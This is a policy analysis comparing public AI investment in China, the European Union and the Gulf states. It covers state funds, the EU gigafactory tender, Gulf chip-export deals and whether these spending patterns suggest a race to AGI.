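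State investors have become more active since then. Lazarus (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that PitchBook, a data company, counted fewer than ten AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Beraja and colleagues found over 20,000 transactions in 24 years, an average of more than 800 a year. PitchBook's count is evidently much narrower, so the two series shouldn't be combined, but both show strong growth.

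### The main national programmes

| Programme | Headline (billion yuan) | Purpose and term |
|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 | Chip industry, registered until 2039 |
| National AI industry fund, 2025 | 60, all from the chip fund | Long-term stakes in AI infrastructure and new technology |
| Central state companies' fund, 2025 | 51 | Strategic emerging industries, with five to seven years to invest |
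| National venture guidance fund, 2025 | 1,000, of which 100 is central government money | Early-stage technology firms, 20 years |
| Bank of China pledge, 2025 | 1,000 | Loans and investment across the AI supply chain, five years |

Adding these amounts together would be wrong. The AI fund is part of the chip fund, which supplied all 60 billion yuan of the AI fund's money, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The Bank of China's money is mostly credit, which borrowers have to repay. Most of the rest is for industries such as chips and biotechnology, which matter for many reasons besides AI.

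The chip fund is the largest fund that clearly exists. Fortune (2024) reported that it raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), almost as much as its two predecessors combined, and that the Finance Ministry is its largest shareholder. The Pentagon requested about the same amount for its AI arsenal in one year, but the Chinese fund already has its capital.

State companies have added more money. The central state companies' fund starts with 51 billion yuan, including about 15 billion that China Reform Holdings plans to supply, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025). *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the insurer China Life was about to form a $737 million chip fund. Cities invest too. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that the AI company 01.AI received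 "hundreds of millions" of yuan from state-backed investors, or at least tens of millions of dollars.

The 60 billion yuan AI fund is the state fund closest to the companies that build advanced models. The industry and finance ministries set it up to speed up investment in AI infrastructure and new technology (Ma and Tan, *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*, 2025). In 2026 it put 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek and joined another investor in a 1.4 billion yuan deal with Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business (TechNode, *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment*, 2026). These two stakes come to at most 2.4 billion yuan, or 4% of the fund.

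According to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an industry ministry official said in October 2026 that the fund had backed a batch of good projects, but did not name the companies or give the sums. Outsiders therefore know the fund's size but not how much it has spent.

### A trillion yuan as a yearly sum

The government has put far less money into China's national venture guidance fund than the fund's announced size suggests. Stanford HAI's timeline recorded the March 2025 announcement as a "$138 billion state VC fund". The fund began operating that December with 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) of government capital and aimed to attract enough other money to reach 1 trillion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*. Two months later, Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026)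 still described the 1 trillion yuan as an estimate.

The fund is meant to last 20 years. Spread evenly over that time, the central government's 100 billion yuan comes to 5 billion yuan (about $0.7 billion) a year. If the fund invests everything in its first ten years and sells its shares over the next ten, the figure is 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) a year.

Only some of that money is for AI. The fund's first preliminary agreements also covered chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace and energy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). If AI gets the same 23% share as in the older state funds, central government money for AI would come to between $165 million and $330 million a year. That is a quarter to a half of the reduced AI budget the White House proposed for the National Science Foundation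 in 2027.

This estimate is low because it leaves out local governments, state companies and state banks. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) reports that the fund's three regional branches are already worth over 50 billion yuan each, so some of the other money has been promised, though it may not have been paid. If the fund reached its full trillion yuan and invested it over ten years, AI's share would be about $3.3 billion a year.

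Even then, the fund could not pay for an attempt to build AGI. It favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan and puts no more than 50 million yuan (about $7 million) into each, according to Caixin Global (2025). DeepSeek is worth more than 600 times that valuation limit. At least 70% of the money must go to young companies. A few of them might become important AI developers, but that would take years, and the fund's managers are clearly planning on that timescale.

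### Research, cheap credit and subsidised computing

Ordinary budgets add to these investments. China's central government budgeted 398 billion yuan (about $55 billion) for science and technology in 2025, 10% more than the year before. The total covers all fields, so it can't be compared with American AI budgets. Beraja and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese government spent up to $10 billion on AI research in 2018, and they put its purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. The research figure is an upper limit, but it is ten times the roughly $1 billion baseline that NSCAI used for American non-defence AI research in 2020, so Senator Rounds's claim that China was spending ten times as much may once have been true.

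The Bank of China's trillion yuan provides a smaller subsidy than the total suggests. The bank reserved at least 300 billion for shares and bonds, which leaves up to 700 billion for loans. If it lent all of that at two percentage points below the market rate, borrowers would save 14 billion yuan, or about $2 billion, a year. The two-point discount is hypothetical, and the bank might have made many of these loans anyway. Easy credit could still matter a lot to a company that no commercial bank would lend to.

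Local governments also make computing cheaper. In 2025, Shanghai offered 600 million yuan of vouchers that companies could spend on computing power, and some inland provinces cut electricity bills for data centres that used Chinese chips. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China, compared with 41 in North America and 44 in Europe and Central Asia. Each cluster counts as one regardless of size, so the figures show that the Chinese state has built many supercomputers but not that it has the most computing power.

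On this evidence, Chinese public support for AI looks larger than American support before 2027, perhaps several times larger. A more exact figure would be hard to defend, because equity, loans, vouchers and research grants cost the state different amounts, and nobody publishes a total.

### Does China want to use AI or to reach AGI first?

China's main AI programme, the "AI+" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025, promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely AI is used, so a ministry could meet them with models that others had developed.

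The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan, published that October, sound more competitive, but the "commanding heights" they call for China to seize are in the industrial application of AI. Xi Jinping had told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should focus on applications. This looks like a diffusion strategy, in which a country gains by spreading AI through its economy. It also fits a pattern of state investment that reaches into poor provinces.

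Some Chinese officials have shown an interest in AGI. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the Politburo may have meant the kind of chatbot that had just become famous. The next month, Beijing's city government published measures to promote AGI. The city also has a state-backed AGI research institute, whose director, Song-Chun Zhu, proposed in 2023 that China treat AGI like the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which had produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. His proposal was a Chinese counterpart to the call for an AI Manhattan Project, and his institute stood to benefit from it. The central government has not announced such a programme.

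The clearest statements about AGI come from companies. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that he would pursue AGI and keep releasing open models, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). DeepSeek's managers said research would come before making money.

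DeepSeek's first outside funding round is therefore a good test of how much the state wants AGI. The company raised just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang supplied 20 billion and the internet company Tencent 10 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). The state's AI fund supplied 1 billion, or about 2%, although it had enough capital to fund roughly the whole round. In May 2026, Lazarus had written that the national chip fund was leading the round and that the money came from the Chinese government, but the final list of investors was quite different.

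A small stake can still bring influence. Liang made every investor except the AI fund put its money into a partnership he manages and leave it there for five years, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026). Beijing has also told several AI companies not to take American money without permission. The government evidently thinks these companies are important and wants a say in what happens to them. But a state may want a say in any strategic industry, and in this case it invested very little.

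China's state AI fund invested in DeepSeek even though the company publishes its best models for anyone to download. That is harder to reconcile with a race for permanent dominance, because a government that expected AGI to give its owner lasting power over everyone else would not want rivals to have those models. Beijing could order DeepSeek to stop publishing later, and an open model doesn't reveal everything about how it was trained, but each release still helps rivals catch up.

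Those who think China is racing can reply that chips are the right thing to spend on. Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips, so giving them more cash might mostly bid up the price of the chips they can get. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible might therefore put most of its money into chip factories, as China has done. On this view, DeepSeek didn't need state money because private investors were already eager to fund it. In the contest model, too, a government adds nothing when its companies are already spending enough, and adds little when money has little effect on the odds of winning.

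Chinese media reported in July 2026 that Liang had told investors that China depended on Nvidia's chips for AI development and still lagged behind the United States. Bloomberg did not verify the transcript, but if it is accurate, his remarks support the claim about chips. Kaidi Gao, an analyst at PitchBook, thinks the Chinese state knows it can't match Nvidia or the leading AI companies, and has chosen to fund chips, computing infrastructure and hardware instead. If Gao is right, China's small stakes in AI developers may reflect the limits of its abilities more than its aims.

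China's spending on chip factories is weak evidence that it is racing to AGI, because the factories would serve almost any aim it might have. China began its national chip funds in 2014, long before political leaders were talking about AGI, and it needs chips for cars, phones and missiles whatever happens in AI. American export controls have given it another reason to make its own. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips they could still get, which helps Chinese chip makers but would slow a race to AGI.

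The corruption scandals and failed projects in the earlier chip funds don't show what the state was aiming at either, because it could have spent badly in pursuit of any goal. An essay in The Wire China argues that critics who dwell on those failures miss a newer approach, "platform state capitalism", in which the government manages a large network of innovators.

Even the people most worried about China have tended to describe a race as a future possibility. Aschenbrenner, who called China a "formidable adversary", wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, suggest that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. If that is why Chinese leaders have held back, they could change course quickly, because they already have an AI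 fund with tens of billions of yuan and a direct stake in DeepSeek.

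## What is the European Union paying for?

The European Union's most famous AI figure is the €200 billion of investment that Ursula von der Leyen announced in Paris in February 2025. The main project was a set of very large computing centres, or "gigafactories". By early December 2026, the EU had up to €1 billion available for them and had not yet chosen anyone to build them. The EU spends most of its AI money on computing time and on helping people to use AI. This makes sense if it wants to depend less on American technology, but it would be an odd way to pursue a decisive strategic advantage.

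### From €200 billion to €1 billion

Von der Leyen said that companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion total, and that the EU's InvestAI initiative would add €50 billion. The EU's own share was less than €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, with EU money carrying some of the risk to attract other investors, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). The EU's first contribution would come from existing programmes.

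In July 2026, the EU invited companies to bid for up to seven AI gigafactories. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan worth about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. Little of this plan is firm under the rules in *Tender Specifications* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), issued by the EU's joint supercomputing body.

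| € billion | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 200 | All the investment that von der Leyen hoped to mobilise |
| 50 | InvestAI's part of that |
| 20 | The planned gigafactory fund, including other investors' money |
| 30 | The gigafactory plan of July 2026, public and private |
| 10 | The most that the EU and its member states expect to pay |
| 5 | The EU's half of that |
| 1 | The part of the EU's half that is available before 2028 |
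| 0 | Payments to gigafactory operators by December 2026 |

Member states have to at least match the EU's €1 billion, bringing public funding for the first phase to about €2 billion. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next seven-year budget.

This money is for computing time, which the EU and the member states will buy over five years. The companies have to raise the money to build and run the centres themselves. EuroHPC JU limits the EU's purchases to 17% of what an operator spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €5 billion, the operators would have to spend about €29 billion on equipment, close to the headline figure of €30 billion. So companies must raise nearly all of the €30 billion first, and would get up to a third of it back later from public customers.

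In a 2025 draft, EuroHPC JU considered grants of up to 35% of the equipment cost. The public share is now almost the same (17% from the EU and 17% from member states), but companies carry more of the risk. If nobody builds a centre, taxpayers lose nothing. This caution slows construction, because a company that can't raise the money can't start.

The firm €2 billion, spread over five years, comes to €400 million a year. Operators have up to 18 months to get a centre running after they sign a contract, so the first payments may not come until late 2028.

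### Will anyone build the gigafactories?

In June 2025, the EU received 76 expressions of interest in AI gigafactories, covering 60 sites, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence gigafactories reality* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said these groups had indicated more than €230 billion of investment. However, an expression of interest doesn't oblige anyone to build.

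The formal contest has moved slowly. The EU planned to open it in late 2025 but postponed it to early 2026, according to Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025), and did not open it until 30 July. Three weeks before the November deadline, the EU had received no bids, and it extended the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of early bids is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for such a complicated contract have little reason to finish early. Five companies, including Nokia and Telia, announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic centre as late as 16 November, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

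Governments were also late. On 5 November, the organisers moved the deadline for the four medium-sized centres to 4 February 2027 but kept the December deadline for the three large ones. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed time to finish national budget procedures and commit their money.

Even that deadline came 22 months after von der Leyen's announcement, which is a normal pace for a large European public project but would be alarmingly slow in a race for a decisive advantage.

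### The rest of the AI budget

The EU already runs 19 smaller "AI factories" built around its supercomputers, with 13 further offices attached (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). They offer free support to small companies. The EU and its member states are putting €10 billion into these sites and the underlying supercomputers from 2021 to 2027. That averages only about €1.4 billion a year, though the European Commission called it the largest public investment in AI in the world in 2025. Some of the money pays for supercomputers also used to model the climate and new materials. In 2024 alone, American agencies awarded AI contracts and grants worth more than half the €10 billion total.

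The EU's yearly research spending on AI is harder to determine. Since 2021, the Commission has aimed to invest €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe, its research programme, and Digital Europe, which helps organisations use digital technology. In October 2025, it said it wanted to double Horizon Europe's AI spending to more than €3 billion a year, which implies that Horizon Europe alone was already spending about €1.5 billion. The second figure is probably higher because it includes more research that uses AI in other fields.

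That same month, the Commission published Apply AI, a diffusion strategy with about €1 billion, largely from existing programmes, to get AI into hospitals, factories, farms and public offices. The €1 billion may overlap with the research figures, so adding them could count some money twice.

Stanford HAI counted $3.7 billion in AI contracts across much of Europe, an average of only about $310 million a year. The count is an imperfect measure of EU spending because it leaves out much grant money and includes the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020.

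### Independence, adoption and trust

European officials have three main reasons for spending this money, and none of them requires Europe to build the most advanced AI first.

The EU wants technological independence, which it calls sovereignty. It relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Each AI gigafactory must therefore have a lead company under European control and keep its operational data in the EU, and it should switch to mainly European software within four years of opening.

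Most of the chips in the EU's AI gigafactories will be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. American cloud companies may also become major customers of the gigafactories, and the services they sell from there may be exempt from the sovereignty rules. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects that the companies with enough demand to make the centres viable probably include those whose dominance Europe wants to reduce. EuroHPC JU requires operators to screen all users, and a public board must approve foreign access that raises security concerns. These are reasonable protections against spying or a sudden loss of service, but they would be less reassuring if the EU thought its foreign customers were about to gain power over everyone else.

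Much of the computing time is for adopting AI. In the first contracts, 40% to 50% of the public share is for ready-made AI services, aimed at public offices and small companies without their own AI experts. France has promised to order €100 million of computing from a gigafactory on French soil. It wants the capacity for public administration, including research and hospitals, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

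The third aim is trustworthy AI, meaning systems that follow European rules on safety, security, data protection and ethics. A hospital might well prefer such a system to a slightly more capable one.

The EU does have some interest in frontier AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, justified the gigafactories by arguing that the next generation of frontier models would need centres with three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's best AI factory. Its machine, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip launched in 2022. This bases the target on what Europe already has, but in a race what matters is how many chips the rivals have.

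The target also became easier to meet. In 2025, the Commission promised about 100,000 of the latest chips at each site. The final rules require the computing power of 75,000 or 100,000 H100s, which an operator could reach with far fewer new chips. At the minimum sizes, the seven gigafactories would equal 600,000 H100s in total, but the EU expects to spread them over at least seven countries. This is fair to the countries that are paying and useful for serving local companies, but poorly suited to training one enormous model. If a public body does want to train one, the operator only has to make its best effort to free up the capacity.

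### Would a "CERN for AI" aim higher?

Von der Leyen described the gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". CERN is the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build machines none of them could afford alone. Researchers had already been asking for an AI version for years, and they generally meant a laboratory with its own scientists.

In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed blueprint for a laboratory that would do frontier research on trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Each year's cost would be about as much as the EU and its member states might spend in total on all the gigafactories. The gigafactories also lack the proposal's central feature, because companies would run them and nobody would be in charge of building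 a European frontier model. The closest project the EU has started is RAISE, a pilot with a little over €100 million to connect scientists who use or study AI with computers and data.

Even if European governments fully funded an AI laboratory, that might not show they believe AI will bring decisive advantage. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. An AI laboratory with the same rules could reach the frontier, but rivals would read its papers and catch up. Its backers could reasonably want it to advance science, improve safety or give Europe a say in how AI develops. A laboratory that kept its strongest models secret would be closer to the American idea of an AI Manhattan Project. European governments have not agreed to pay for either kind of laboratory.

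### Disbelief, discouragement or a lack of money?

The EU has weak fiscal powers. Its budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income, it can't raise most taxes itself, and every member state has to agree to each seven-year budget. These limits explain much of the gigafactories' odd design. The contracts commit the EU only to money from the current budget because that budget ends in 2027, and national governments have to provide half of the public funding because the EU has so little money of its own.

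Fiscal weakness doesn't explain the size of the EU's AI spending so well, because European leaders have found ways around it when they were frightened enough. They borrowed jointly for a recovery fund of about €800 billion after the pandemic struck in 2020, and in 2025 they agreed on €150 billion of loans for defence.

The next budget is a better test, because the Commission could set new priorities. In July 2025, it proposed spending nearly €2 trillion from 2028 to 2034. A competitiveness fund and Horizon Europe would together receive about €409 billion of this, including roughly €50 billion for digital technology. That would be a large increase for digital projects, and AI would get a good part of it. But the €4 billion provisionally allocated to gigafactories is 0.2% of the whole proposal. Member states had not agreed on the budget when the gigafactory contest opened.

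National governments, which can tax and borrow, have not rushed to make up the shortfall either. France's €100 million is the minimum needed to match the EU's first payment to a medium-sized centre. By July 2026, nine of the 27 member states had not joined the purchasing agreement. One of them was the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Europe may instead be a discouraged laggard, which in the contest model can spend little on a prize it values highly. If Europe were an equal rival, spending the full €10 billion, or $11.4 billion at the rate in the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), would imply that it saw only about a 0.09% probability that a $50 trillion prize exists. If Europe thinks it has already lost, the spending is almost no guide to how likely it thinks the prize is. Von der Leyen's claim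 that leadership was "still up for grabs" is only weak evidence against this explanation, because few politicians would announce that they had given up.

A government that expected AI to bring decisive advantage, but doubted it could win the race, would still fear the winner. It would want to watch its rivals' progress, slow them down or prepare defences. The gigafactory programme does none of this, and its centres don't have to be able to handle classified information. National armies and intelligence agencies may be doing such work in secret. Or European leaders may be relying on the United States to do it, though that would be hard to reconcile with their efforts to depend less on American technology.

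The European Union's AI policy is easier to explain if its leaders don't believe AI will bring a decisive advantage. They may instead see AI as something like energy, which every economy needs and which is risky to buy entirely from abroad. They would then pay for some domestic supply, help companies use AI and write safety rules, as they have done.

European leaders can expect AI to become very capable and still propose spending only a small share of the EU budget on it. In May 2025, von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, decades earlier than people had thought when they negotiated the current budget. Two months later, her Commission proposed spending about 2.5% of the next budget on all digital technology, including AI.

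## What are the Gulf states buying with their AI investments?

Unlike the European Union, the Gulf monarchies have large cash reserves, cheap energy and a few rulers who can commit both quickly. They have bought shares in American AI companies and are building data centres at home. In return they get investment gains, rent and permission to import American chips. They put much less effort into trying to build the most advanced AI themselves.

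### The funds and what they have paid

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), invests in AI mainly through two companies, G42 and MGX. G42 builds data centres and sells AI services. MGX is an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024, with G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as founding partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42 and chairs MGX.

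Saudi Arabia works mainly through Humain, an AI company that its Public Investment Fund (PIF) set up in 2025. Qatar has the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), its sovereign wealth fund, and a newer national AI company called Qai.

| Investor | Headline | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | $49 billion fund | Commitments from many investors, and stakes in 14 companies |
| G42 | $30 billion data centre on a planned 5-gigawatt campus | A consortium with American partners, and a first phase under construction |
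| Humain | More than 6 gigawatts of data centres | A $2.6 billion share purchase by Aramco, loans of up to $667 million and a first 100 megawatts under construction |
| QIA | Funding rounds of $65 billion and $1 billion | One investor's part of each round |

MGX's fund is not all public money. 卜 reports in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, citing Bloomberg, that investors include pension funds and other sovereign wealth funds, and that Abu Dhabi had never before raised so much from outsiders. MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year.

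The size of a funding round can make a participating fund look far bigger than it is. According to figures in Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), MGX took part in rounds worth $237 billion at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI between January and May 2026. If MGX kept to its yearly limit, it supplied at most about 4% of that money.

The investments have done well. MGX told Bloomberg that its Anthropic stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when the shares began trading in November (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). That is twice what MGX planned to invest in a year, though a fall in the share price could wipe it out. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion when trading began, so MGX probably owns only a few per cent of it.

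QIA has also invested in Anthropic more than once, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. When QIA backed the chip maker SambaNova, it said it was looking for promising companies at the growth stage (Zawya's *Qatar Investment Authority participates in SambaNova's $1bln Series E funding round*). Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield plan to put £2.5 billion into a data centre with the British power company Drax, according to 东方财富网's *布鲁克菲尔德与卡塔尔国家人工智能公司Qai将向Drax的数据中心投资25亿英镑* (2026).

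Humain has the widest gap between plans and funding. In September 2026 it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors and still planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At $30 billion per gigawatt, the cost of G42's data centre, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion, which is roughly 15% of Saudi Arabia's yearly output and a fifth of PIF's assets.

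The Saudi state is unlikely to pay that bill alone. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) describes Humain preparing to list on the stock market and seeking outside capital while the kingdom reins in its spending. In November the state oil company Aramco completed its $2.6 billion purchase of 49% of Humain (*Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, Arab News, 2026). The price implies a value of about $5.3 billion for the whole company. The Saudi state controls both companies, so the deal moves money within the state as well as funding AI.

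A week later, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million in two loans. The larger, $373 million, is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt of computing, while the smaller is for chips that would use only 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Nexithon thinks Saudi Arabia expects electricity connections to become scarcer than chips. But an infrastructure fund might prefer to finance power lines because they last for decades, while chips last only a few years.

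Construction has started on a modest scale. Humain and a partner have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). In October, Humain invited bids for another 100-megawatt centre in Riyadh, which is estimated to cost $1 billion to build (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)). Together, these 200 megawatts would provide about 3% of the 6 gigawatts.

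Some of these sums are large for small economies. MGX's $10 billion a year is nearly 2% of the UAE's output of roughly $550 billion, whereas US federal contracts and grants for AI in 2024 came to about 0.02% of US output. This comparison overstates the UAE's spending, because the MGX figure includes other investors' money and MGX buys shares that it can sell. The $10 billion is also well under 1% of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth, which probably exceeds $1.5 trillion. In Saudi Arabia, the Aramco purchase and the infrastructure loans together come to about 0.3% of output.

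### Trillion-dollar pledges and modest models

The largest figures are pledges to invest in the United States, and they should not be counted as AI spending. In March 2025 the UAE promised $1.4 trillion over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion that May and raised it to nearly $1 trillion in November. The White House put its agreement with Qatar at $1.2 trillion of "economic exchange". All three cover other industries, including energy, manufacturing and aviation.

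The pledges are also hard to believe as spending plans. To meet its pledge, the UAE would have to invest $140 billion a year, a quarter of its output and 14 times what MGX planned. Saudi Arabia's pledge is about as large as PIF's entire portfolio, and Qatar's is more than five times the country's yearly output. The pledges are better understood as diplomatic gestures, though some real investments will later be counted towards them.

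American officials sometimes blur the difference between direct investment and pledges or other kinds of holdings. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Federal Register notice announcing easier chip exports, values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. American investment statistics show only tens of billions, so the larger figure must include pledges or other holdings.

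The Gulf states build their own models. Abu Dhabi has Falcon, from a government research institute, and Jais, an Arabic model that G42 helped develop. Humain offers ALLaM, and Qatar has Fanar. The governments don't publish comparable budgets for these models. The models serve Arabic speakers better than many foreign ones did, and they let ministries run AI on their own machines. None is among the world's most advanced.

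Abu Dhabi has published several of its models for anyone to use. The first version of K2 Think, a reasoning model that its AI university released with G42 in 2025, was built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Building on an existing model is a cheap way to get a good local one and keep researchers in the country, but it relies on others having done the most expensive work.

### How the Abu Dhabi exchange works

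The UAE's largest project is a campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, which the UAE and U.S. governments announced when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such campus outside the United States. The first gigawatt is named Stargate UAE after OpenAI's American data-centre venture, and G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

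The UAE first offered capital, agreeing to invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. The White House described a larger commitment in 2025, saying that the UAE would build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

It also offered land and energy. The original site covers 26 square kilometres, and Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Energy and sites may now be worth more in the deal than cash, because AI companies raised over $416 billion in the first half of 2026 and could probably have replaced Abu Dhabi's money more easily than a site with gigawatts of power.

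The third thing the UAE gave up was a possible alternative supplier. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China.

In return, the United States allowed exports of American chips to the Gulf. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Approvals began much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department cleared G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 each of Nvidia's newest chips, or their equivalent.

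The terms improved on 10 July 2026. Under the new rule, three groups in the UAE can receive advanced chips without a licence:

- Government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Two Emirati AI companies, which Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, identifies as G42 and Core42. Their approval is temporary.
- Listed American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Apple and xAI.

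The licence exemption applies only if everyone who receives or uses the chips is on the list, so an Emirati bank that wants its own chips still needs a licence. MGX is not on the list either, but the Commerce Department intends to review its licence applications favourably.

Political ties came with the chips and may partly explain why the UAE got them. The rule also makes it easier for the UAE to buy military goods, and the official notice includes praise for the country's "key role" in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* describes the chip access as a reward for that help.

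There may also have been private reasons. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. The sequence of events doesn't prove that the investment led to the rule, and the war and the 2025 agreement are sufficient to explain it. But both sides had interests in the deal besides AI strategy.

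The table shows the campus's progress. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Humain expects about 27,000 chips to need 84 megawatts. The chip numbers are estimates based on the assumption that the same ratio holds in Abu Dhabi.

| Stage | Power | Approximate chips | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | 64,000 | Due by the end of the year |
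| All of Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | 320,000 | Under construction, at a cost of $30 billion |
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | 1.6 million | Planned, with the design under review |

In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year", so the opening was close to its deadline but not officially late.

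If the 2025 terms applied to the whole of Stargate UAE, the Emirati AI company G42 would get a fifth of the site's gigawatt, or 200 megawatts, and the UAE would help to build at least another gigawatt in the United States. The UAE would therefore support at least 2 gigawatts of new computing, and G42 would control at most a tenth of it. Those terms would be bad for a country trying to overtake the United States, but they could suit one that wants rent, a share of the profits and reliable AI services. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished centre could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the best models.

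### What the Iran war changed

Soon after the war started in February 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Iran has also attacked Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and is near the Stargate site.

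Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was redesigning the project. The first phase would probably stay where it is, with better protection from air attack, and the remaining 4 gigawatts would be spread around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, interceptors, jamming equipment and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

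The redesign will presumably cost more, though Reuters could not establish how much more or whether it would cause delays. Splitting the campus makes it less useful for training a single huge model, because training works best when the chips are close together. The split matters much less for answering users' questions, which separate sites can do independently.

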